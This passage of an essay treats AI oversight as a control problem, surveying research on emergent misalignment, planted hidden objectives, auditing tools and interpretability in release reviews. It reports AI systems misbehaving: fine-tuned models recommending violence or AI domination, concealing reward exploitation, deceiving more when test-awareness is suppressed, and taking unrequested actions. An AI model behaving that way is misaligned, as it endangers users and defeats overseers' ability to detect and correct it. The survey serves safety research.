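Error control needs a much simpler model than control that acts on causes. As a commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, an ordinary thermostat measures the outcome, which is the room's temperature. It doesn't need information about whether the weather or an open window made the room cold. A regulator that acted on causes would have to detect the open window and predict how much heat the room would lose.

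Much software supervision is error-controlled, meaning that the developer corrects a fault after users report it. This works for errors that a company can undo, such as a wrong bill. It fails when a single error is catastrophic, because the overseer gets feedback only after the loss she was supposed to prevent. If a network fails to brake for pedestrians in five different kinds of situation, and its overseers discover each kind only when it occurs, five people may be hit before the overseers know about all five.

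Engineers can sometimes use error control to prevent a loss by applying it to something that changes before the loss occurs. For example, when a car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, the error it corrects is a gap a few metres too short, which is harmless. Leveson's hazards serve the same purpose because they also precede the loss. An overseer still has to know which early change leads to the loss and how much time she has to respond, so she needs a model of how the loss occurs, though not a complete one.

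Some losses may come without an early sign. A coding agent can delete the only copy of some records with one command, without any smaller error first, so the overseer has to act on the cause by predicting or blocking the command. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that an agent must already have a model of its environment if it has to succeed at many long tasks without learning from repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it.

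### How crude a model can be

A controller can often manage with a very inaccurate model if she knows how inaccurate it may be. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane, in centimetres, and suppose that

x′ = ax + u

where x′ is the distance one moment later, u is the controller's correction, and a is a number that describes how the car drifts if left alone. With a = 2 and no correction, the distance doubles every moment. The controller doesn't know a, but she always applies the correction u = −1.5x. Then

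x′ = (a − 1.5)x

and the car returns to the middle of the lane as long as a − 1.5 is between −1 and 1. The same rule therefore works for every a between 0.5 and 2.5. If a = 2, a distance of 100 shrinks to 50 and then 25. If a = 1, the car goes to 50 on the other side, then to 25 on the first side, and so on. But if a = 2.6, the distance grows to 110, then 121, and the car leaves the road.

This is a simple case of robust control. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes the method as design for a true system that lies within a known distance of an approximate model. Here the approximate model is a = 1.5 and the error has to be less than 1. The bound also lets an engineer calculate a safety margin. Suppose a is between 1 and 2 and the wind can push the car up to 10 centimetres each moment. The car's new distance from the middle of its lane is then at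 most 10 centimetres plus half its old distance, so a car that starts in the middle stays within 20 centimetres of it.

The controller needs only a rough idea of how the car drifts, but she has to know which way her own action pushes it and how quickly she gets feedback. If the steering worked in reverse, so that x′ = ax − u, the same rule would give x′ = (a + 1.5)x, and the distance would at least double every moment for every a in the range. If her information were one moment old, she would apply −1.5 times the previous distance, and the car would swing off the road whatever the value of a.

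Even designs called "model-free" need some knowledge of this kind. *Model Free Control = Youla-Kucera PI Control* (2026) argues that one popular method assumes an equation for how the process responds, and that its users must estimate how strongly the control action affects the process.

### Learning a control rule from data

A controller can sometimes find a safe rule from observations that don't reveal how the process works. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) ask whether one rule would be safe for every model that fits a set of measurements. This applies the condition for merging states to possible models of a process.

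For example, suppose x′ = ax + bu, and the controller knows neither a nor b. She sees the process once at x = 1, applies u = −1, and the next value is 0. She can infer that a = b, though both might be 2 or 200. The rule u = −x then gives x′ = (a − b)x = 0, so she can keep the process at 0 without knowing the value of a or b.

This depends on a perfect measurement. If x was really 1.01 when she read it as 1, then b = 1.01a and her rule gives x′ = −0.01ax. That is harmless if a = 2, but if a = 200 the deviation doubles at every step. *Minimal Experiments for Robust Stabilization* (Peregudin and Dinh, 2026) proves a general version for linear systems. With exact measurements, the data can be enough to find a stabilising rule even if they don't determine the process. With any measurement error, however small, the data must also be rich enough to determine how the state of the process changes.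 The theorem assumes no prior limit on what the process could be. If the controller in the example knew that a was below 50, her rule would still be safe.

An overseer who only has to keep a process safe needs to know less about it than one who wants the best possible performance. *Data informativity* (2019) finds that, apart from a special case, data sufficient to design the best controller by a standard measure of performance also suffice to identify the process completely. Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, gives conditions under which an inaccurate model still leads to the best control. At each moment, the best action according to the model must also be the best action for the true process, even if the model predicts the wrong results. But Malikopoulos assumes the controller can measure the full state of the process throughout.

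There is also a limit to what a controller can learn as she goes along. Guo considers a process

y′ = f(y) + u + w

where f is completely unknown, w is a limited disturbance, and L measures roughly how steeply f can rise or fall. If L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, some feedback rule keeps every such process within bounds. If L is 2.91 or more, every possible rule fails for at least one process, even a rule that learns from everything it has seen.

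Guo reports a similar limit on how long a controller can go between checks. Suppose a process changes continuously, its rate of change can be as much as L times its size plus a constant, and the controller checks it every h seconds and holds her action constant in between. A rule that keeps every such process within bounds exists if Lh is less than about 1.39, but not if Lh is more than 7.53. With L = 0.1 per second, a controller who checks every 10 seconds can keep the process within bounds, but one who checks every 80 seconds can't guarantee it.

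### What a human overseer needs to know

The theory supports a weaker version of the pessimist's first premise. A human overseer needs to distinguish the network states that call for different actions, to know what her own actions will do and how soon, and to have a limit on how wrong her model can be. The model doesn't have to be complete, or even accurate. If a single failure would be catastrophic, she needs all this before the first failure. No theorem requires that her model describe the network's internal computations, although she may have to examine them if two states that call for different actions look the same from outside.

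The car's operator could meet these requirements with a crude model if she knew when stopping is unsafe and how long the car takes to stop. The engineer who reviews the coding agent would need a more detailed model, because she faces many kinds of decisions.

The limit on error is the hardest requirement to meet. In the example of the car in its lane, the controller's rule was safe only because a was in fact between 0.5 and 2.5, as assumed. For an ordinary machine, an engineer can often get such a limit from physics. Physics provides no such limit on how far a trained network's behaviour can depart from what its overseer expects, so somebody has to establish one by studying the network or by restricting the conditions in which it runs.

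## Whether people can predict a network's behaviour in new cases

An overseer with an adequate process model of a network should be able to predict what the network will do in situations nobody has tried, and should know how often such predictions are wrong. Researchers have tested this ability mostly on language models, so their results apply more directly to the coding agent than to the car.

### What users infer from a few answers

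People often decide where to use a language model after seeing only a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from them. They define the human generalisation function,

b(x | x′, f)

as a person's estimate of the probability that model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen its answer to a different question x′.

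In an online survey that collected 18,972 examples, respondents estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects that included mathematics, literature and law. People didn't revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs that would lead people to revise. The revisions followed a pattern, since BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise.

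A more capable model can do worse in practice if its abilities don't fit the pattern users expect. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets no errors, then gives the second model everything and gets 100 errors, all in single-variable calculus.

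Whether those errors matter depends on what they cost. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, the first model earns 100 and the second earns 200 − 100c, so the second is worse whenever c is more than 1. A sensible user relies on a model only if

b > c / (1 + c)

which is 50 per cent when c = 1 and 99 per cent when c = 99. When errors are expensive, people use the model only where they feel almost certain, so the damage comes from cases in which they are certain and wrong.

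The survey data fit this reasoning. Larger models did better on the questions people would have given them when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. Those models are now several generations old, so the comparison between them is only of historical interest. The respondents also saw a single answer from a model they could not identify, whereas an engineer may have worked with the same coding agent for months. Her experience should help with familiar kinds of task, but it helps less if the agent's behaviour on a new kind of task depends on something she has never had reason to notice.

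### A result that experts did not foresee

AI researchers know much more about language models than the people in that survey, but a discovery called emergent misalignment surprised them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it.

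The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks, as the researchers had expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. One answer suggested hiring a hitman to a user who complained about her husband, and another recommended that AI enslave humanity. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect almost disappeared in weaker models. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and a coherent answer with a score below 30 counted as misaligned.

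Betley and colleagues then changed the training examples to find out which part of them mattered:

- **Secure code.** Similar tasks with safe solutions did not produce the effect.
- **Requested insecure code.** The same flawed code did not produce it either if the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class about security.
- **Compliance with harmful requests.** Models fine-tuned to stop refusing such requests obeyed them, but did not become broadly misaligned.
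- **Numbers.** Lists of numbers written by a model that had instructions to be evil, with many entries like 666 and 911, did produce it. It was strongest when the test question had the same format as the training examples.

A developer who checked the code examples for harmful statements would have found none. The researchers suggest that the intention the examples imply is what matters, but say much about the cause remains unclear.

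Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment largely by luck. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recounts that the original experiment tested whether a model that writes insecure code can report that it does so. While trying out the model, Betley happened to ask how aligned it was with human values. It gave itself a low rating, and a colleague suggested checking whether the rating was accurate. In its final wording, one of the questions that revealed the misalignment gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time, so a tester has to ask it 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, and Betley thinks the team would probably have missed it if they had used the smaller set.

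Before publishing, the researchers surveyed experts about what they expected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey was pre-registered (its plan was recorded beforehand) and that the experts failed to predict the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues) says the survey showed the result to be "highly unexpected". Neither summary gives the number of experts or the wording of the questions, so the survey is good evidence that the result was a surprise but doesn't measure how well experts predict. It also covers a single finding, which became famous because it was surprising. Researchers rarely publish a paper to report that a model generalised as expected, so famous surprises make experts look worse at prediction than they are.

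### Whether the surprise was justified

In the peer review file for *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one of *Nature*'s referees finds the result very surprising, while another argues that nobody should have been surprised. The second referee cites earlier work showing that a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a narrow set of examples could weaken refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues reply that this is a different fault, because their models still mostly refuse harmful requests but give harmful answers to harmless ones. They write in the supplement that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted behaviour of this type. A controller has to act before she knows the result, so an explanation that experts can give only afterwards is of little use to her.

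The sceptical referee also questioned the size of the effect. On questions the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 per cent of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that the rates were much higher for GPT-4.1, and cited rates of up to 40 per cent with other training data, such as bad medical advice. They added that a model which sometimes tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so in only a few per cent of answers. From a safety engineer's point of view they are plainly right, but the low rates make the effect harder to study. The most affected of the original freely available models was misaligned only 6 per cent of the time, according to a post about *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

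How easily an expert could have predicted misalignment also depends on what counts as misalignment. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may give financial advice when a user asks "What is your wish?" *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* classes this as overfitting, since the model is repeating its training where it doesn't apply. The post reserves "misalignment" for a general change of character, such as hostility to people on every subject. An expert could have foreseen the overfitting more easily than such a change.

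Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends on superficial features of the data. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced misaligned answers. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice didn't misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A developer who had seen only the first experiment might have wrongly concluded that a few good examples give lasting protection.

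The experiment shows how an expert can draw a false general rule from a clean-looking result. Answer length had seemed irrelevant, but it determined whether the cure worked. The experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't show that emergent misalignment is an illusion.

### Why the model learns the broad lesson

Soligo and colleagues asked why fine-tuning a model on narrow examples of misbehaviour teaches it to misbehave more broadly. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice on just one subject, but only if the training adds a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, it learns to give bad advice in general, which is, informally, a simpler lesson than giving bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else. The general version fits the training examples with less error, and its behaviour holds up better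 under small disturbances to the network.

This could improve a developer's process model, since she might now expect a network to learn the broad lesson whenever it is easier to learn than the narrow one. But to apply that expectation to new data, she needs to know which broad lesson is easy for that particular network to learn, and the number lists contain no explicit sign that the lesson is malice.

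Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think a developer can find out part of this before training. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations at one layer to get a central point m. Then they ran it on 822 other prompts and measured how far each prompt's activations a lay from that centre:

distance = 1 − (a · m) / (|a| |m|)

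The distance is 0 if a and m point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. After fine-tuning, the prompts nearest the centre drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. In the original models the correlation was close to zero.

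So the misbehaviour doesn't spread at random. But the correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides the variation within each group. The researchers also reported the layer with the best correlation in each case, although the pattern held at many layers. Distance ranks the prompts but doesn't predict how many answers will be harmful. When Li and colleagues reworded prompts or added random text to them, distance no longer predicted how the harmfulness would change. A direction fitted to each dataset did predict the change, but fitting it required the fine-tuned models' answers.

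They also rewrote training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. So, as with answer length, a person who reads a dataset for its meaning can miss something that changes the outcome.

### Forecasts from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for scoring forecasts of model behaviour. It has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given kind of failure more common. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception and sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Ten of the datasets teach one specific failure and six are harmless. The other 16 come from real training collections, most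 of them with bad examples mixed in at 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

To find out which failures emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each question 20 times. Each question had four options, one of them misaligned. A failure counted as emerging if the model picked the misaligned option significantly more often than before, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. The final test used 426 cases with datasets and models that the forecasters had not seen, including only the five most capable models. Failures emerged in about 22 per cent of these cases.

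The main score is the AUROC, the probability that the forecaster rated failure as more likely in a randomly chosen case where it emerged than in one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

| Forecaster | What it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model about to undergo fine-tuning | A sample of the training data | 0.448 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 leading models | The same sample | 0.653 |
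| Inkling, an open model trained on past cases | The same sample | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The sample and four summary numbers | 0.785 |
| A simple statistical formula | The four summary numbers | 0.801 |

Leading models did little better than chance when they had only the data to read. The formula did better by splitting the problem into four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
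- how strongly and consistently the new data push towards this failure, as rated by an AI that inspects the data
- how strongly the data push towards whichever failure they encourage most
- how often the model already picks the misaligned option

The formula multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. That probability depended mostly on the third number, which fits the finding that bad examples tend to teach a broad lesson.

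Its probabilities were also fairly honest. When it forecast a 30 per cent chance, failures emerged roughly 30 per cent of the time, and the average gap between forecast and frequency was about 5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues measured this partly with the Brier score,

(1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if not. Lower is better. Someone who answered "22 per cent" every time would score about 0.17, and the formula scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 with the same four numbers, worse than the constant answer, even though it ordered the cases almost as well as the formula did. An overseer who had to choose a cut-off for action would have been misled by its probabilities.

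On a version of the test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the formula was right 69.7 per cent of the time. If it is equally accurate on both, a developer could use it to screen 1,000 planned training runs, of which 220 would fail. The developer would reject about 153 of the runs that would fail and 236 of those that would not. About 67 of the remaining 611 runs would fail, so screening would cut the failure rate from 22 to 11 per cent. The formula is therefore useful for deciding which runs to examine first, but it could not safely replace the examination.

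The study tested only AI models and statistical rules as forecasters, so it doesn't measure human skill. A person could easily learn the formula, which has only four inputs, but would still need an AI to read the data and supply two of them.

The forecasts have other limits. Chen and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, whereas developers also train models by rewarding them for success and use far more data. The forecaster checks only for failures that someone has specified, so it would not have revealed emergent misalignment before Betley's team discovered it. Picking an option in a quiz is also different from behaving badly in a conversation. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models did better on the quiz in most comparisons, but their advantage in long conversations with an automated auditor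 was too small to distinguish from chance.

### From one subject to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour in one field from its behaviour in another. A persona here is a pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". The researchers fine-tuned five models from several families on examples of a persona in one field, such as unsafe medical advice. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, and measured how often each resulting model showed the persona in that field and in others.

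The two rates followed a straight line after a change of scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z, so that a rate of 16 per cent corresponds to z = −1, 50 per cent to z = 0 and 84 per cent to z = 1. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medical advice and do-it-yourself advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time should give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 31 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84 per cent, the do-it-yourself rate should rise to about 54 per cent. A developer who has measured the line on earlier models can predict a new model's do-it-yourself rate from its medical answers alone.

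When the researchers fitted the line to all five models at once, it explained at least 90 per cent of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of fields in the main comparison. To test prediction, they also left out one model at a time and predicted its results from a line fitted to the other four. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For unsafe advice, some models were far from the line. In going from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66, so a prediction based on the other four would have badly misjudged how fast the problem spread in this model.

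A developer can also use the line to predict which of her control actions will work. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced bad behaviour in other fields only by weakening what the model learned in the training field. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 training schedules it tested improved the model's wider behaviour while keeping the training error as low. Mukherjee and colleagues found one action that changed the slope: adjusting only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less in all ten pairs of fields they tested. The same action did not reduce the spread of sycophancy, which was about as common outside the training field as inside it.

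A process model should contain relations like this one, because it links something the developer can measure and something she can change to a result she cares about. But it requires earlier measurements in both fields, and someone has to think of the second field, and before 2025 nobody had connected insecure code with marital advice.

### Average rates and rare failures

Both forecasting methods predict how common a behaviour will be, which is sometimes all a controller needs. A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset makes one choice that covers every later conversation, so she doesn't have to know which conversations would go wrong. But the engineer who reviews the coding agent has to judge particular changes, and she can't identify the harmful ones just from knowing that 2 per cent of changes are harmful.

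An average can also hide the failure that matters. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model choose the misaligned option every time on one of the 200 questions in Chen and colleagues' test, but doesn't change its answers to the other 199. The average rises by half a percentage point, and a change in one question is too small for their statistical test to detect. The benchmark would record that no failure emerged, so a forecast of no failure would get a perfect score, even if the one question described deleting customer records and that was the only failure the company cared about.

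Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Without the trigger, these models look normal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and finds that some can change greatly even when the overall rate is low. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that models with emergent misalignment rate themselves as more harmful, which might give an overseer some help, but a general rating doesn't identify the trigger.

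Mukherjee and colleagues' line becomes unreliable at low rates too. If the intercept α is wrong by 0.3, a predicted rate of 50 per cent should have been 62 per cent, which is a modest error, but a predicted rate of one in a million should have been more than four in a million. Low rates also give little data for fitting the line. If k of n answers show the persona, the researchers estimate the rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) before they change the scale. If none of 100 answers show the persona, the estimate is about 0.5 per cent, whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

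If the coding agent runs 10,000 commands a day and does something irreversible once in 100,000 commands, the company suffers a loss about every ten days. At once in 10 million, it suffers one about every three years. Each rate in Chen and colleagues' benchmark comes from 4,000 answers, and a test of that size would most likely contain no failures in either case.

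## How far the insides of networks have been explained

The cause of a rare failure might leave a trace in a network's activations long before the failure happens, and an overseer who could read that trace would not have to wait for the failure. Whether she can read it depends on how much of the network researchers can explain, and on whether their explanations reveal anything she could not learn by questioning the network. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models.

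### The share that researchers can explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrived at its answers to many different prompts. Their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in these cases they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

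The figure of a quarter is the share of prompts for which the researchers judged that they had learned something interesting, not the share of the network they understood. They describe the cases they published as a biased sample.

A failure to find something is also hard to interpret. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tool may have had no feature for the planned word. A tester looking for a plan to delete records would need to know which explanation was right.

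Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of features, also leave some of the variation in those activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that their autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Even 99 per cent would not be enough for a safety engineer, because a condition that arises once in a million inputs adds almost nothing to the total variation. An autoencoder could miss it and still score very well.

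### One answer traced from start to finish

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows what a successful explanation looks like. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their diagram has these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that push the model towards naming a capital.
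3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features that push it towards "Austin".
4. The model writes "Austin".

The diagram describes a replacement model built from 30 million features to stand in for Haiku. The researchers tested whether Haiku works the same way by changing its activations while it ran.

| Change inside Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
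| Suppress the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model names something that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

These results are good evidence that Haiku works out the state first. A controller can use them to predict what happens when she changes one of the variables.

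The four steps leave out a lot. The Dallas features also push directly towards "Austin", without going through Texas, so the model combines reasoning with something more like a memorised association. Other features push against "Austin" just before the model writes it, and the researchers suspect that these regulate its confidence. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Haiku's activations exactly, so the full diagram includes "error nodes" that represent the difference, and nobody can interpret them. The replacement model also copies Haiku's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, so those patterns remain unexplained. The researchers also removed the weaker connections and sorted the remaining features into groups by hand.

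These omissions matter little for a question about Texas, but they would matter to an engineer who wanted to stop a coding agent from issuing a dangerous command. If she suppressed the main route to that command, a shortcut missing from her diagram might still produce it. Lindsey and colleagues say that almost every prompt they studied had several routes operating in parallel.

### Finding an objective that somebody planted

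A better test of usefulness is to hide something in a model and see whether investigators can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks of reward models, the networks that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal that it was exploiting these quirks, then gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it.

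Three teams discovered the objective. They could examine the model's weights and its training data, and they used autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it. This result is some evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

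Lindsey and colleagues examined a version of Haiku with the same kind of hidden goal. They found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed reward-model biases. They then wrote 100 short questions and statements and gave each one to the model twice, as plain text and as the start of a conversation with an assistant. The feature was active in 1 of the 100 plain texts and in all 100 conversations. The goal had apparently become part of how the model represented the assistant, whatever the conversation was about.

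They also checked whether this feature and several related ones affected the model's behaviour:

- **Extra poems.** Asked for a poem, the model usually added a second rhyme about the task of writing it. Suppressing the features cut the probability of this addition from about 48 to 12 per cent.
- **Emergency calls.** After listing law schools, the model told users to ring the emergency number in 42 per cent of samples and to vote in 56 per cent. With the features suppressed, the figures fell to 6 per cent and zero.
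- **Chocolate.** Asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features changed this to "vegetables", but most of the push towards chocolate came from ordinary cooking features that had nothing to do with reward models.

The researchers trained the model to encourage voting in political discussions, but not to add poems or recommend emergency calls. The features therefore link its training to behaviour that a developer might not have thought to test. The chocolate habit is less reassuring, because the model learned it directly during training and it became partly independent of the goal that once explained it. Someone who monitored only the reward-model features could have missed a similar habit.

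Before relying on this method, a tester would want to know how often it raises false alarms, which requires running it on models with no hidden goal, and how well it works when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues knew the hidden goal, and the features came from a tool trained on text that included fictional documents describing it. They warn that their method would quite probably miss the computation that matters in a real safety audit.

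### Whether access to the internals beats asking questions

*AuditBench* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator is an AI agent, which talks to a model over several turns and then states what it thinks the hidden behaviour is. Because the agent stays the same while its tools change, any difference in success should come from the tools. They are of three kinds:

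- **Questioning tools.** The agent can change how it prompts the model. For example, it can write the first words of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation.
- **Internal tools.** The agent can use sparse autoencoders to read the activations and steering to change them.
- **Questioning tools with an assistant.** Another language model invents many varied prompts for the questioning tools.

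Agents with the third set of tools did best, so in this test a better way of asking questions helped more than access to the network's internals. This is evidence against the claim that an overseer has to look inside, but it applies only to the tools that the benchmark included. The benchmark also tested AI investigators, and a person might get more or less from the same tools.

A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), did better. It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a description in ordinary words. The second is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both parts for the accuracy of the rebuilt activations, which favours informative descriptions.

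On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the alternatives, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Their success without that data answers one of the doubts about the four teams. It doesn't contradict *AuditBench*, because the tests used different tools and target models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two parts could in principle develop a private code, in which a phrase helps with rebuilding but misleads a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main examples by other methods. But a person reading a new description doesn't know how often such descriptions are wrong.

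Planted behaviours are also limited as evidence because the researchers know there is something to find and know when an investigator has found it. When an audit of a model without a planted behaviour finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may have failed.

### Predicting the effect of training from inside

Persona vectors are a case in which an internal measurement predicted what training would do. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, researchers need only a description of a character trait in words, such as "sycophantic", to extract its direction automatically. They collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

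v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

For example, with two activations per answer, sycophantic answers might average (3, 1) and other answers (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0), so a higher first activation indicates more sycophancy and the second activation is irrelevant. If further training moves the model's average from (1, 2) to (2, 2), that is a shift in the sycophantic direction, and a developer might expect the model to flatter people more.

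Runjin Chen and colleagues tested this expectation in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They fine-tuned two small open models on many datasets. For each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up), they compared the shift along the trait's vector with how strongly the finished model displayed the trait. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, so the shift accounted for about 58 to 94 per cent of the variation.

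They could also predict, before training, which datasets and individual examples were likely to produce the trait. To do this, they measured how much further a dataset's answers lay along the vector than the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. A developer can then remove the examples or refuse the dataset. This method improves on the forecasts in the last section, in which leading AI models that only read a sample of the data did little better than chance.

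Some of the correlation reflects a general change for the worse. The shift for one trait still correlated with the expression of a different trait, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.86. A developer who saw the "evil" reading rise would have good reason to inspect the model, but the problem might be sycophancy.

The method is also limited to traits that somebody has named. A developer with a persona vector for evil might have had some warning of emergent misalignment before anyone discovered it, because evil was a trait she could already describe. Like the forecasts in the last section, the measurement concerns the model's average tendency and not its particular actions.

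### What interpretability has contributed to release decisions

Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting the tests they ran before release. Anthropic first included results from mechanistic interpretability in its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has used them regularly since. Its cards give some idea of how useful the tools are in practice.

The review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in 2026, shows how much time matters. A team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to examine the model before Anthropic let its own staff use it as an agent. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, says that the team ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. It also says that the review missed the most worrying behaviours, which were found only later.

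The internal tools were more useful once researchers knew about those behaviours. Features connected with breaking rules, hiding things and strategic manipulation were often active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary from the same site, describes an automated system that picked out transcripts in which certain features were unusually active. It also reports that pushing the model's activations towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while pushing them towards negative emotions made such actions rarer. A developer who relied on common sense might have tried to make the model safer by pushing it towards positive emotions. As in the example of the car with reversed steering, a controller has to know which direction her action will move the system.

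In some cases the developer did not resolve a concern that the tools revealed. The technology site allthings.how reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested increased its deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model before that work was complete.

The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.1. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them. The groups included these:

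- The model leaves out a warning that it internally represents as important.
- It takes an action nobody asked for while representing the user as having approved it.
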